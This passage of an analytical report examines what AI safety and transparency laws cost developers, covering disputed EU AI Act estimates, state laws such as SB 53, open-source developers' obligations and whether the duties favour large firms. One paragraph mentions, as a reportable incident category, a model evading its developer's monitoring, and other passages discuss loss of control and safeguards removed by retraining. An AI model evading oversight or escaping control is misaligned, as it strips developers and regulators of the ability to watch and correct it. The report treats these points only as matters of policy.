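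The same formula gives about €175,000 to €249,000 for the eight-person startup that ranks job applicants. Per employee, that is about eight times what the 100-person company would pay. The exact multiple is unreliable because the 50–50 split was an assumption, but small companies will still pay more per employee because the cost is largely audits and one full-time salary.

The final Act lets makers of hiring tools check their own conformity instead of paying an outside body, as the study assumed they would have to. Without the outside audits and reviews, first-year costs for Cobbaert's company would fall by €77,000 to €114,000.

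### The dispute over the European figures

The Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry US think tank, publicized these estimates in a 2021 report, which Mueller announced in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. The report estimated that the Act would cost €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. It also estimated that a small business with €10 million in turnover would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits.

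CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that the Center had misused CEPS's study. The Center appeared to have applied the 17% to all AI spending, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems. Renda's team had assumed that high-risk systems were 10% of the total, and the Commission expected between 5% and 15%. The Center had also assumed that no company would make its products accurate or document them unless a law required it.

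These two corrections explain almost the whole gap. If every AI system in the EU had to comply and no company had already done any of the work, the study's upper estimate for 2025 would be €11.4 billion, close to the Center's figure. Taking 10% of that and reducing the result by 36% gives about €730 million, close to the study's own figure of €726 million. Conformity assessments bring the study's total to €1.5 billion.

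Mueller stood by the report in an exchange in Tech Monitor, calling the 10% assumption arbitrary and saying that sectors with high-risk uses make up as much as 35% of the European economy. But the Act regulates uses, not sectors. In education, as CEPS pointed out, the high-risk category covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not timetabling software. CEPS's argument is stronger, although its 10% was also a guess.

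CEPS's complaint about the €400,000 figure is weaker. It suggested that the Center had probably just added €330,000 and €71,400. The sum does match, but Renda and colleagues had added the same numbers and published the total. Mueller's mistake was to apply the figure to a small business, when it was the top of the range for a 100-person company with no quality management system. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that such a case would be "truly exceptional", because most of the companies concerned already had such systems.

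### How the numbers spread

People repeated the figures without their conditions. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, changed "up to €400,000" to "at least €400,000" and called the amount a one-off cost. ACT (2025), an app industry group, brought the 17.22% figure into the American debate over state laws.

Both numbers were still in use in 2026. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026), a research paper on automating compliance, repeats "up to 17%" and "as high as €400,000". Fortune's commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) attributes the 17% to "industry estimates", which leaves out that the European Commission paid for the study and that it concerned a draft European law. Neither figure describes SB 53, the RAISE Act or Europe's duties for general-purpose models. Those European duties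 weren't in the draft that the study priced.

The percentage has also changed its meaning. Let *I* be what a developer would invest in a project without the law, and *C* the cost of compliance. The share of the whole budget that goes on compliance is

C / (I + C)

Renda and colleagues divided the compliance cost by the project's other costs and got 17.2% (29,277 / 170,000). ACT describes this result as a share of the total cost of building a system, but that share would be 14.7% (29,277 / 199,277). The difference is small here, but it grows quickly as compliance becomes more expensive relative to the project. If compliance costs as much as the rest of the project, the first method gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

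The Fortune commentary also reports that PerceptIn, an autonomous driving startup, budgeted $10,000 for compliance and paid more than $344,000 for each deployment. That may be a fair warning about rules for self-driving vehicles, but publishing a safety framework is a different kind of work.

Researchers at the Harvard Kennedy School calculated that a 200% increase in fixed compliance costs would turn a startup's operating margin from 13% to −7%. If nothing else changes, that 20-point drop requires the startup to have already been spending 10% of its revenue on compliance. A startup that spent 1% would lose two points.

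### An estimate for general-purpose models

In December 2023, while negotiators were finishing the AI Act, the nonprofit The Future Society estimated what the proposed rules for large models would cost. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) used the strictest text under negotiation, the European Parliament's Article 28b, which would have required testing with independent experts, technical documentation and a quality management system. The estimate is out of date because the Act that passed is different, but it remains the most detailed one for models of this kind.

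| Training compute | Investment | Compliance cost | Share, C / (I + C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €60.7 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234.5 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

From the first row to the last, compute rises a hundredfold while the compliance cost rises by about 70%. The cost falls as a share of investment because most of it is fixed.

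The €824,000 for a model at 10^24 operations has three parts. Internal evaluations cost €362,500, which pays five extra people San Francisco salaries for three months. External evaluations cost €101,162, and documentation and quality management cost €360,000.

About €330,000 of the third part is a figure that The Future Society took from the Commission's impact assessment, and it matches the top of Cobbaert's range for a quality management system. So both the €400,000 that critics quote and 40% of an estimate that supporters use to show that compliance is cheap are based on one expert's experience with medical devices.

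The Future Society concluded that costs were "negligible" and openly recommended stricter binding rules for models trained with 10^24 operations or more. It called its assumptions conservative, and several are, including high salaries and a second round of external tests for models that fail the first.

Its investment figures, however, understate compliance's share of investment for most small labs. It counted the full purchase price of the chips, as if they would be used for only one model. It also assumed €41 million in staff costs for models of every size, which is half of OpenAI's reported staff spending for 2022. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, those staff costs are two thirds of the investment, and few small labs spend that much on staff.

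If a lab spends €5 million on a model and has the same €824,000 compliance bill, compliance makes up about 14% of the total (0.824 / 5.824). For a €1 million project, it would be 45%. Startup founders have reason to fear these shares, which come from the same estimate as the 0.07%.

Most €5 million projects avoid the full duties because they can't afford to train a big enough model. If a rented H100 chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (a tenth of the peak speed that Guido Appenzeller of a16z cites), reaching Europe's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million in rent alone. Reaching the state threshold of 10^26 costs about $140 million. The project most likely to have the full duties on a €5 million budget is one that spends nearly all of it on retraining someone else's systemic-risk model.

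The 30-person lab in Lyon would pay about $1.4 million to rent computing power for 10^24 operations, and its total budget could plausibly be €5 million. As the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model, it doesn't have to run safety evaluations or set up a quality management system. If its technical documentation costs €30,000, the upper figure that The Future Society took from the Commission for a high-risk system, it would spend 0.6% of its total budget on documentation. The copyright policy and the training-data summary would add to that, but neither has a comparable estimate.

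By contrast, the startup with $3 billion in funding and a model above 10^26 operations has the full European duties, but compliance would take less than 1% of its funding even if the true cost were ten times the estimate. The burden on such a company is more likely to be the time compliance takes from a few senior researchers, who are hard to replace even with ample funding.

### The price of a safety evaluation

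Evaluations are the cost most likely to have changed since 2023. The Future Society assumed that an outside evaluator charges $3,000 a day and works ten days a month, and that an ordinary evaluation takes one month and a frontier evaluation three months. It added €30,000 for the evaluator's other costs and the pay of the developer's staff who help. It also assumed a 10% chance that a model trained with 10^24 operations would need a second evaluation, and a 90% chance for a model trained with 10^26. The resulting estimates were €101,162 for the smaller model and €410,201 for the larger.

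The Future Society's figures were estimates rather than market prices, based partly on safety checks for cars, machinery and medical devices. Academics and nonprofits such as METR did most external testing at the time, and The Future Society noted that their spending was no guide to what a commercial evaluator would charge.

Renda and colleagues had faced the same difficulty. They found test costs in other industries ranging from €100 to €1 million and chose €10,000 as their estimate. The experts at their workshop wouldn't endorse that figure and suggested that AI testing might cost more because it had no common procedures.

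The internal evaluation figure also counts only salaries. It excludes the computing power needed to run the tests, which now often involve giving a model long, multi-step tasks and repeating each one several times. A lab testing for dangerous abilities may also need specialists in biology or computer security. There seems to be no public price list or survey of evaluators' fees, so the 2023 amounts are best read as a lower bound on the cost of seriously testing a frontier model.

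### Official estimates in the United States

American agencies usually estimate paperwork in hours. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an American Enterprise Institute analysis, collected two official estimates for rules that resemble parts of the frontier laws.

The first estimate is for the privacy risk assessment that California's consumer privacy law requires of businesses that sell personal information or use automated technology for significant decisions. After talking to people in the industry, the state's economists estimated that an assessment would take each business 120 hours in the first year and 18 to 36 hours in each later year. At the average wage they used, $56.40 an hour, the first year costs $6,768. Will Rinehart points out that many small businesses would have to hire someone, and that a consultant at $148 an hour would raise the first-year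 cost to $17,760.

The second comes much closer to SB 53. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, proposed that companies training very large models or running very large computing clusters answer a quarterly survey. It expected at most 15 respondents and estimated that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 respondents, that is about 333 hours each, or about $18,800 at the Californian wage.

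Several trade groups told the Bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of Pundi X, a company that helps shops take cryptocurrency payments, suggested that compliance would cost each company $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

The actual cost of compliance is unknown because the Bureau didn't finalise the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule only as a proposal, and President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on in January 2025.

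There are good reasons to doubt official estimates of compliance hours. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The review found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on an analyst's personal judgement and rarely checked their estimates once companies began filing.

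Even so, the official method gives a rough estimate for a small frontier developer in the US. If a compliance officer and a lawyer each spent 40 hours on the seven-item transparency report and a procedure for reporting incidents, the work would cost about $5,700 at the wages California used ($42.67 and $100.61 an hour). If the true figure were ten times higher, it would still be only about 0.04% of $140 million in chip rent.

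### Asking language models for an estimate

Rinehart also asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply with the same rules. For California's privacy risk assessment, Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours in the first year and ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250, compared with the official estimate of 120. For the federal survey, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140, compared with the official estimate of 333.

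*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) repeated the exercise on the June 2025 version of the RAISE bill. The models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. That version still required independent audits and banned the release of unreasonably risky models, but the current law does neither. If lawyers did all the work at the Californian wage, the first year would cost $108,000 to $283,000. The top of that range is 0.06% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

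Rinehart reads the results as a sign that official estimates are too low, but they are weak evidence for that. The models had no timesheets or invoices from companies that had complied with these rules, because no such records existed yet. A plausible breakdown of tasks is easy to write but hard to check. The three models were also trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three experienced compliance officers would be.

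The models' estimates for the federal survey differ widely. Claude's is four times ChatGPT's, and the other two fall on either side of the official number. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and offers the models' answers as a gut check, which is about right. The method would be more useful if someone tested it on a rule whose real cost is known.

### What surveys and budgets measure

Nobody appears to have published a count of the staff, hours or fees that compliance takes, though there has been enough time to make one. By early December 2026, large developers had been under SB 53 for eleven months and under the European duties on AI models for sixteen.

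There seems to be no official estimate of what developers would spend to comply with either SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 looked at costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules and running a proposed public computing cluster.

Surveys mostly measure how worried businesses are about compliance. In a US Chamber of Commerce poll reported by CIO Dive, 65% of small business owners were concerned about compliance and litigation costs from differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology, up 14 points from 2024. Almost none of these owners can have trained a frontier model. The poll is decent evidence that small businesses feel uncertain about differing state laws, but it doesn't measure what any one law costs them.

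The dollar figures from startup advocates also concern other rules. *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness*, by Engine, a group that represents startups, says that notices, reporting and impact assessments cost tens of thousands of dollars at first, plus ongoing costs. That figure concerns laws on high-risk decisions, such as Colorado's, so it is more relevant to the job-ranking startup than any estimate for SB 53.

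The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* repeats the Center for Data Innovation's old total in its headline, but it also cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association. That study puts annual operating costs at €300,000, certification at more than €200,000 and personnel at €100,000. These figures come from an industry group and are at least as high as Cobbaert's. Even so, they suggest that the €31bn total overstated how many companies would have to certify a high-risk product, not how much certification would cost each of them.

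### What the largest companies already did

Companies in SB 53's upper tier might spend most of the cost of compliance anyway. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Bloomberg Law that they are "basically already doing these things" (*AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law*, 2025). Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, likewise wrote that it "will not require many changes" for most AI companies. The New York State Senate found that publishing safety frameworks was already an industry practice among major developers, but that some of them gave the public too little information or gave it inconsistently.

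This makes the laws cheap to comply with. But Mueller, arguing against the Commission in 2021, told Tech Monitor that the case for a law is weaker if companies already do the work. The Commission answered that the public's safety can't depend on companies' goodwill.

Both points are sound, and together they mean that the cost can change over time. Business as usual is whatever a company would do without the law. If competition would otherwise lead a lab to cut its testing budget next year, the law starts to cost that lab money then, because it starts to change what the lab does.

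Even the most careful lab has some new work to do. It has to summarize the risks of internal use every quarter, meet three states' incident deadlines, and justify each material change to its framework. Lawyers have to decide what to redact as a trade secret, which Bloomberg Law reported was one of the questions companies were struggling with.

Illinois's yearly audit is probably the largest new expense, and nobody has published a price for it. At The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day, an audit that took 60 working days would cost $180,000, not including the time employees spend answering the auditor's questions.

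## What is different for open-source developers?

Open-source developers sometimes can't comply with a rule no matter how much they spend, because it may require information or control that they gave up when they published their work. Cost estimates don't account for this, because they assume that a developer who spends enough can comply.

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, traces the problem to an assumption behind many policy proposals that a single company makes a product, decides who gets it and can govern what they do with it. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers fits that description because it knows its customers, can read its logs, and can fix the model or switch it off. An open-source project may have dozens of contributors who have never met, no revenue, and nobody whose job includes signing a legal filing. Once people have downloaded its weights,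 they run copies on computers the project has no access to, and deleting the download page doesn't remove those copies.

Reporting rules fit some open-source developers worse than others. A large company that publishes a model's weights has lawyers and money, but it can't see who uses the model or recall it. A volunteer has the same limits and also lacks lawyers and money, but rarely has duties under the frontier AI laws.

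### Documents, tests and incidents

Documentation is the easiest duty for open-source developers to meet. They know what their models are for, which languages the models support and what the licences allow, so the seven-item transparency report is no harder for them than for other developers.

Reporting rules are harder to apply when someone unaffiliated with the developer substantially alters a model. *More on SB 53*, a Substack essay, raises the question of whether the original developer must then update its transparency report. The developer may not know about the change, and with open weights the person who made it may be anonymous. SB 53 requires the report when a frontier developer itself releases a model, so the better reading is that the original developer has no duty to report on the altered version. But the person who altered it usually isn't a frontier developer, so that version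 may have no report.

Developers can also test an open-weight model before release, but the version they test isn't quite what people will run. A company that hosts its model can add filters and watch for suspicious accounts. A downloaded model has only the safeguards it learned in training, and further training can remove them. A realistic test therefore has to include versions that the testers have retrained to stop refusing dangerous requests. That costs more than testing only the released model, and it can't cover every variant that somebody might make later. If a tester finds a dangerous ability after release, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make people switch to it.

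Of the reporting rules, incident reporting suits open-source developers least. A developer that hosts its model may see an attack in its own logs, but an open-source developer will probably hear about one from a user, a journalist or the police, if at all. The deadlines in California and New York start only once the developer finds out about the incident, so it doesn't break the law by not knowing, but the state learns less.

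Some of California's incident categories hardly apply after an open release. Nobody can steal weights that anyone may download, and a model running on someone else's computer can't evade its developer's monitoring because the developer isn't monitoring it. Both kinds of incident can still happen before release, while the weights are private and the developer's own staff are using the model.

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight frontier model and loses control of it, and a person dies. The company that rented out the server may know more about what happened than the model's developer. But the three state laws don't require the server company to report the incident unless it is also a frontier developer.

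### What developers on Hugging Face write about the AI Act

Hugging Face is the largest website for sharing AI models, so it is a good place to look for open developers' response to the EU AI Act. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, collected the text of public repositories created up to September 2, 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. A repository holds a model, a dataset or a demo application, and most have a card, a page of documentation written by the owner. The researchers searched about 4.2 million cards, a million discussion threads and more than 70 million commit messages (the short notes developers attach to each change) for the Act's name, abbreviation and regulation number.

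Two people then read and labeled every match independently. They agreed on 96% of the labels and settled the rest by discussion. Many matches were false, mostly because "AIA" is also the international code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

That left 1,394 cards with a relevant mention of the Act, or 0.033% of the total, along with 41 discussions and 132 commits. Of the 1,012 model cards in that group, 955 had a statement about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners wrote that their model complied, while others wrote that users were responsible for complying. The statements were mostly about who was responsible and gave little information about what anyone had done to comply.

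Nine cards included a claim that the Act, or part of it, didn't apply. One owner argued that a model trained with less than 10^23 operations can't be general-purpose, mistaking the Commission's indicative criterion for the Act's definition.

The 0.033% figure is not a compliance rate. The search would have missed any developers who complied without naming the Act, for example by publishing a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, and a card that claims compliance may be wrong. The search covered only English text and public repositories. The total includes datasets and demo applications, which aren't general-purpose models, and many models too small or too lightly modified to have duties under the general-purpose rules. Counting only model cards raises the share to 0.05%, but there seems to be no count of how many of those two million models the rules cover.

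Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also review more worrying research. Stalnaker and colleagues found that only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a licence in machine-readable form. The open-source exemption requires a suitable licence, so some developers who rely on it probably don't qualify. Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 model cards and found that they usually included technical details but largely omitted safety information. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want Hugging Face to check repositories automatically, tell owners when they need to document something, and give them a template.

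The researchers also found a case in which the Act contributed to the removal of models from the site. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, announced that it had deprecated them to tidy up its range of models and to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. The announcement doesn't show how much each reason mattered. Any documentation duty is awkward for old models, because the people who assembled the training data may have left and the models bring in little money. Withdrawal is then the cheapest way to comply, but it makes earlier experiments harder for researchers to repeat and doesn't remove the copies that people already have.

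### An economic model of openness rules

An exemption for open models gives developers a reason to open their models, but a very strict definition of "open" may discourage them from trying. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) use game theory to work out when a rule has each effect.

One player, the generalist, makes a general-purpose model, and the other, the specialist, fine-tunes it for a particular use. Before they start, a regulator chooses an openness threshold *θ* from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public, with no restrictions on use). It also sets a penalty *p*, which the generalist pays if its model is less open than the threshold. The penalty can be a fine or the cost of duties from which open models are exempt.

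The game has three steps:

1. The players bargain over *δ*, which sets the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model.
2. The generalist chooses an openness level *ω*, or decides not to release the model.
3. The specialist improves the model from its starting performance, *α₀*, to a final performance, *α₁*.

Revenue equals final performance. The generalist's payoff is

(*εω* + *δ*(1 − *ω*))*α₁* − *α₀ω* − *cα₁*(1 − *ω*) − *p*

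where *ε* is the value of the reputation it gains from openness, *c* is the cost of running the model, and *p* applies only if *ω* is below *θ*. As the model becomes more open, the generalist gives up sales revenue and spends more on documenting and releasing the model, but it saves on servers because users run the model themselves. The specialist's payoff is

(1 − *δ*(1 − *ω*))*α₁* − (*α₁* − *α₀*)²/*ω* − *cα₁ω*

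The middle term is the cost of improving the model, which falls as the model becomes more open.

Qiu and colleagues solve the game backwards. For any openness level, the specialist does best by raising performance to

*α₁* = *α₀* + *ω*(1 − *δ*(1 − *ω*) − *cω*)/2

The generalist can predict this, so it compares its payoffs from three options: staying closed and paying the penalty, opening the model enough to meet the threshold, or releasing nothing. In equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its own choice.

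For a weak model with *α₀* = 0.1, *ε* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.01, values from an example by Qiu and colleagues, a generalist that stays closed earns 0.049 before any penalty. The calculation here sets *δ* to one half to keep the arithmetic simple. The table gives the generalist's payoff from meeting each of four possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Final performance | Generalist's payoff if it complies | Penalty needed to make it comply |
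|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.046 | More than 0.003 |
| 0.4 | 0.239 | 0.040 | More than 0.009 |
| 0.8 | 0.457 | 0.001 | More than 0.048 |
| 1.0 | 0.595 | −0.041 | None is enough |

If the openness threshold is 0.4, a small penalty is enough to make the generalist open its model, and the specialist's payoff rises from 0.05 to 0.118. If the threshold is 1, the generalist would lose money by complying, so it keeps the model closed and pays the penalty if the penalty is below 0.049, and releases nothing if it is higher. A regulator that penalizes anything short of complete openness can therefore end up with no model at all.

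In the full game, the players also renegotiate *δ* once they know the rule. Qiu and colleagues find that some rules then leave both players better off than no rule would, provided the starting model is weak. If it is already strong, the generalist can earn a lot by selling access, and a rule that opens the model at best moves money from the generalist to the specialist.

The model shows the direction of a rule's effect but not its size, because nobody has estimated these values for real companies. It includes only one generalist, so it leaves out competitors. It puts openness on a single scale, although a developer might publish its weights and keep its data secret. Qiu and colleagues assume that more openness and better performance are generally good, but acknowledge that a regulator would also have to weigh safety risks.

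Under the model, the actual laws appear to do little to encourage openness. In Europe, the exemption for ordinary open-source models mainly spares developers technical documentation, which costs up to €30,000 by the earlier estimate. A company that earns millions from a closed model won't give it away to save that much. No exemption covers frontier models, so opening one saves its developer no paperwork.

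### Changes that open-source developers won in California

Open-source developers have persuaded California legislators to fix some requirements that suited them poorly, though in laws other than SB 53. Slater describes the Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do that, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, a free operating system, and some versions have no central user accounts. The law also seemed to make people responsible even if they had only contributed code to an operating system or an app.

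After open-source groups objected, legislators revised a follow-up bill, AB 1856. The revised bill exempts anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it, and clarifies that the duties don't apply to mere software components. Colorado took a similar approach. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, dropped its opposition to AB 1856 after the changes but still objects to the original law on privacy grounds.

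The other change is closer to AI reporting. California's AI Transparency Act requires AI companies to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems make, so that people can check where the content came from. It also required a company to revoke the licence of anyone who modified its system so that the system no longer complied. In June 2026 GitHub, the code-sharing site, joined Mozilla, Hugging Face and the AI company Black Forest Labs in asking for a change to SB 1000, a pending bill that kept this rule. They pointed out that open-source licences are permanent and irrevocable, which is why other developers can safely build on the code.

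The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, disagreed and called the law good on balance. In a template letter for Californians to send to their senators, it accused the companies of deliberately misunderstanding open-source licences.

The coalition got most of what it wanted. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the version of SB 1000 enacted on September 30 lets a provider send a notice instead of revoking a licence. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it breaks the law, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee doesn't, the provider must tell the Attorney General. The provider has no duty to monitor licensees, so an open-source developer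 doesn't have to act when an anonymous user changes the system without its knowledge.

The same law removed an exemption for small projects. The old version covered only systems with more than one million monthly users, but SB 1000 covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. A hobbyist whose image generator has 100 users now has to embed the hidden marks, as far as technically feasible, and offer a free tool for checking them, which can be a third party's. Before SB 1000 passed, TechInformed reported penalties of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. At that rate, a violation lasting 30 days would cost $150,000.

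Slater wants regulation to match open-source developers' obligations to what they know and control, not to exempt them. He adds that getting such changes takes technical and legal expertise. Small projects rarely have lawyers. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, supported the licence change. Large companies had much less reason to defend the one-million-user threshold, which may help explain why it was removed.

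### AB 412, a duty without a size exemption

AB 412 is a California bill that would require developers of generative AI to list the copyrighted works they used for training. Legislators delayed it in July 2025 (Mullin, 2025, *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*) and took it up again in 2026. Although it is a copyright bill, it shows how a disclosure duty without a compute or revenue threshold affects small developers.

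The EFF's main objection is that nobody can comply. In a June 1 letter, EFF (2026) told a California Senate committee that the US Copyright Office has no efficient way to identify registered works or match them with their owners. A website may mix registered and unregistered photographs, and an owner may register a work after the developer has checked. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), a reprint of an EFF post, adds that software companies can register code without showing it to the public. A developer could hardly recognize such code in its training data.

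AB 412 would apply to anyone who makes a generative AI model available to Californians. An amendment in May 2026 exempted universities and governments, but hobbyists, nonprofits and most open-source projects remained covered. A volunteer who fine-tunes a model on medical text has no duties under SB 53 but would probably have to keep a list under AB 412. The EFF wrote in June 2025 that a two-person startup would face the same burdens as Google or Meta, with penalties of up to $1,000 a day for each violation under the bill's text at the time.

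The EU's requirement to summarize training content is much easier to meet, because a summary can describe sources without listing every work. The lab in Lyon can therefore reasonably produce one.

Supporters of AB 412 say that creative workers need leverage against large AI companies. The EFF replies that copyright owners have already filed more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies in the US. Those lawsuits show that many owners can sue, but they don't show how many others never learned that a company had used their work.

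A size exemption would protect hobbyists but wouldn't make the Copyright Office's records searchable. Established software companies also object. Their trade group, BSA, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026 that the latest amendments hadn't resolved its concerns. The EFF might well oppose even a version that was cheap to follow, because it believes AI training is very likely legal under fair use. But it has strong evidence that the list is impractical, especially for people who can't pay anyone to attempt it.

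### Can openness replace reporting?

Some advocates think open developers need fewer reporting duties because openness itself makes AI safer. In a letter on SB 1047 published in August 2024, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI called open source "one of the clearest pathways" to reducing risk. Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, repeat someone else's test on the same version, and publish the result. Users of a closed model depend much more on what the company chooses to disclose, and it can redact trade secrets.

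The argument became national in the summer of 2026, when the Trump administration considered restricting open-weight models. Nvidia organized an open letter defending them, which Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations signed. According to Slater, the signatories argued that open weights widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and contribute to security. They asked for targeted measures against genuine risks instead of sweeping restrictions. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open-weight models, since it sells the chips people use to run them and agreed in September to buy Hugging Face.

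OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic didn't sign, according to Masnick (2026) in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, a post on the blog Techdirt. Anthropic replied that it doesn't support a ban on open-weight models. Masnick, a sharp critic of the company, thinks its position would still outlaw everything that makes open models good. Anthropic had released no open-weight models by then, so it has an opposing commercial interest.

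The main argument against relying on openness is that outside scrutiny begins at release, when it is too late to take the model back. If a researcher finds that a closed model gives expert help with a biological weapon, the company can block those requests the same day. With an open-weight model, everyone with a copy also learns from the researcher's warning what the model can do. They can remove its safeguards and have no reason to report doing so.

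How much that matters depends on how dangerous the models are. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, written during the 2024 debate over SB 1047, argued that strict rules on releasing large models would make sense if the models could threaten humanity's survival, and that otherwise the bill looked like overkill. Slater also cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that safety depends on how people deploy a model as well as on the model itself. They are surely right that a hospital's procedures matter a great deal when it uses a small model to summarize medical notes, but nobody supervises how a stranger uses a model that could help them make a weapon.

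Outside scrutiny also needs people who are willing to do it. Among the Hugging Face discussions that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues studied, 15 alleged a violation of the AI Act, but one user opened ten of them, and others reported that user as spam in three cases. Four of the other five were about licences or copyright. Because these complaints concerned legal compliance, they provide little evidence of how well outsiders find dangerous abilities. But they suggest that publishing a model doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it carefully.

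Openness can reasonably replace some documentation, but not a risk assessment before release. Outsiders can inspect an open model's architecture and measure what the model does, but they can't tell from the published weights which tests the developer ran, what it found or why it went ahead with the release. The EU's open-source exemption roughly follows this division.

Open developers could find incident reports especially useful if they were allowed to read them. Qiu and colleagues find that closed models are several months ahead of open-weight ones in capability, so a report of a serious incident with a closed model could warn open developers before they release an equally capable model. But California keeps the reports confidential, and its yearly summary may come out after the weights are online.

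## Do reporting duties favour large companies?

The argument that safety reporting protects large AI companies starts with the fixed costs of compliance, which take a bigger share of a small company's budget. According to this argument, fewer startups therefore enter the market, some existing ones leave, and investors put less money into the rest. Large companies then face less competition, even if nobody intended it.

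The arithmetic at the start of the argument is correct, but whether the rest follows depends on how compliance costs compare with a company's other costs and on which companies the law exempts. AI laws are too new to have produced much evidence, but economists have studied older accounting and privacy rules for years.

### Compliance costs by company size

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Trebbi and Zhang, estimates that mid-sized firms spend a larger share of their wage bill on following government rules than the smallest or largest firms do. The paper bases its estimates on the jobs people do at individual workplaces and descriptions of the tasks in each job. Firms with around 500 employees spend a share 47% higher than the smallest firms do and 18% higher than the largest. The largest firms' share is therefore about 25% higher than that of the smallest.

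The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* (2024), which summarises an earlier version of the research, says fixed costs help explain why the share falls between mid-sized and large firms. It lists two other causes, tiered rules and uneven enforcement. Exemptions for small firms, and regulators who concentrate on bigger ones, would explain why the smallest spend so little.

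The measure leaves out payments to outside lawyers and accountants. A Cato Institute brief on the research cites surveys in which outside advisers make up only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a ten-person company with no lawyer on staff probably depends on them more. Wage data also can't include firms that never opened because the rules deterred their founders.

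The state AI laws put light duties on small frontier developers and full duties on those with at least $500 million in revenue. If the full duties cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.4% of revenue for a company at the threshold and 0.002% for one with $100 billion. A company with $499 million would pay almost nothing. A fairly large developer just above the threshold that competes with Google therefore has more reason to complain than a startup does.

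The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a closer comparison because it requires managers of public companies to assess their own controls over financial reporting and an outside auditor to check that assessment. Congress later exempted companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares from the auditor's check, and gave most newly listed companies up to five years before they need one.

*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that audit fees in a sample of 98 companies rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year the companies lost their exemption. Fees had already risen by $80,000 the year before, when some companies were preparing, and rose by another $47,000 the year after. GAO had to use total audit fees because auditors don't itemize the work the exemption covers, and its sample doesn't represent all public companies.

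Larger companies pay more in total, but smaller ones pay more relative to their revenue. In a 2023 survey that GAO cites, companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance, while those above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. The gap was wider in the law's early years. Fox News reported GAO figures showing that the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at companies worth over $1 billion.

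Illinois's yearly audit is the nearest equivalent in AI. An extra $219,000 would be about 0.04% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. AI safety auditors may well charge more, since few people have the experience Illinois requires, but only an extremely high fee would change which companies can compete.

In testimony to a House subcommittee, Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) said that lawmakers designed the exemptions from Sarbanes-Oxley to reduce direct costs, such as fees, but that the law also has important indirect costs that may arise regardless of a firm's size. An AI company might, for example, drop a useful project to avoid explaining its risks in a public document. A revenue threshold prevents this at small companies only if it exempts them from publishing the document.

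### What happened after Europe's privacy law

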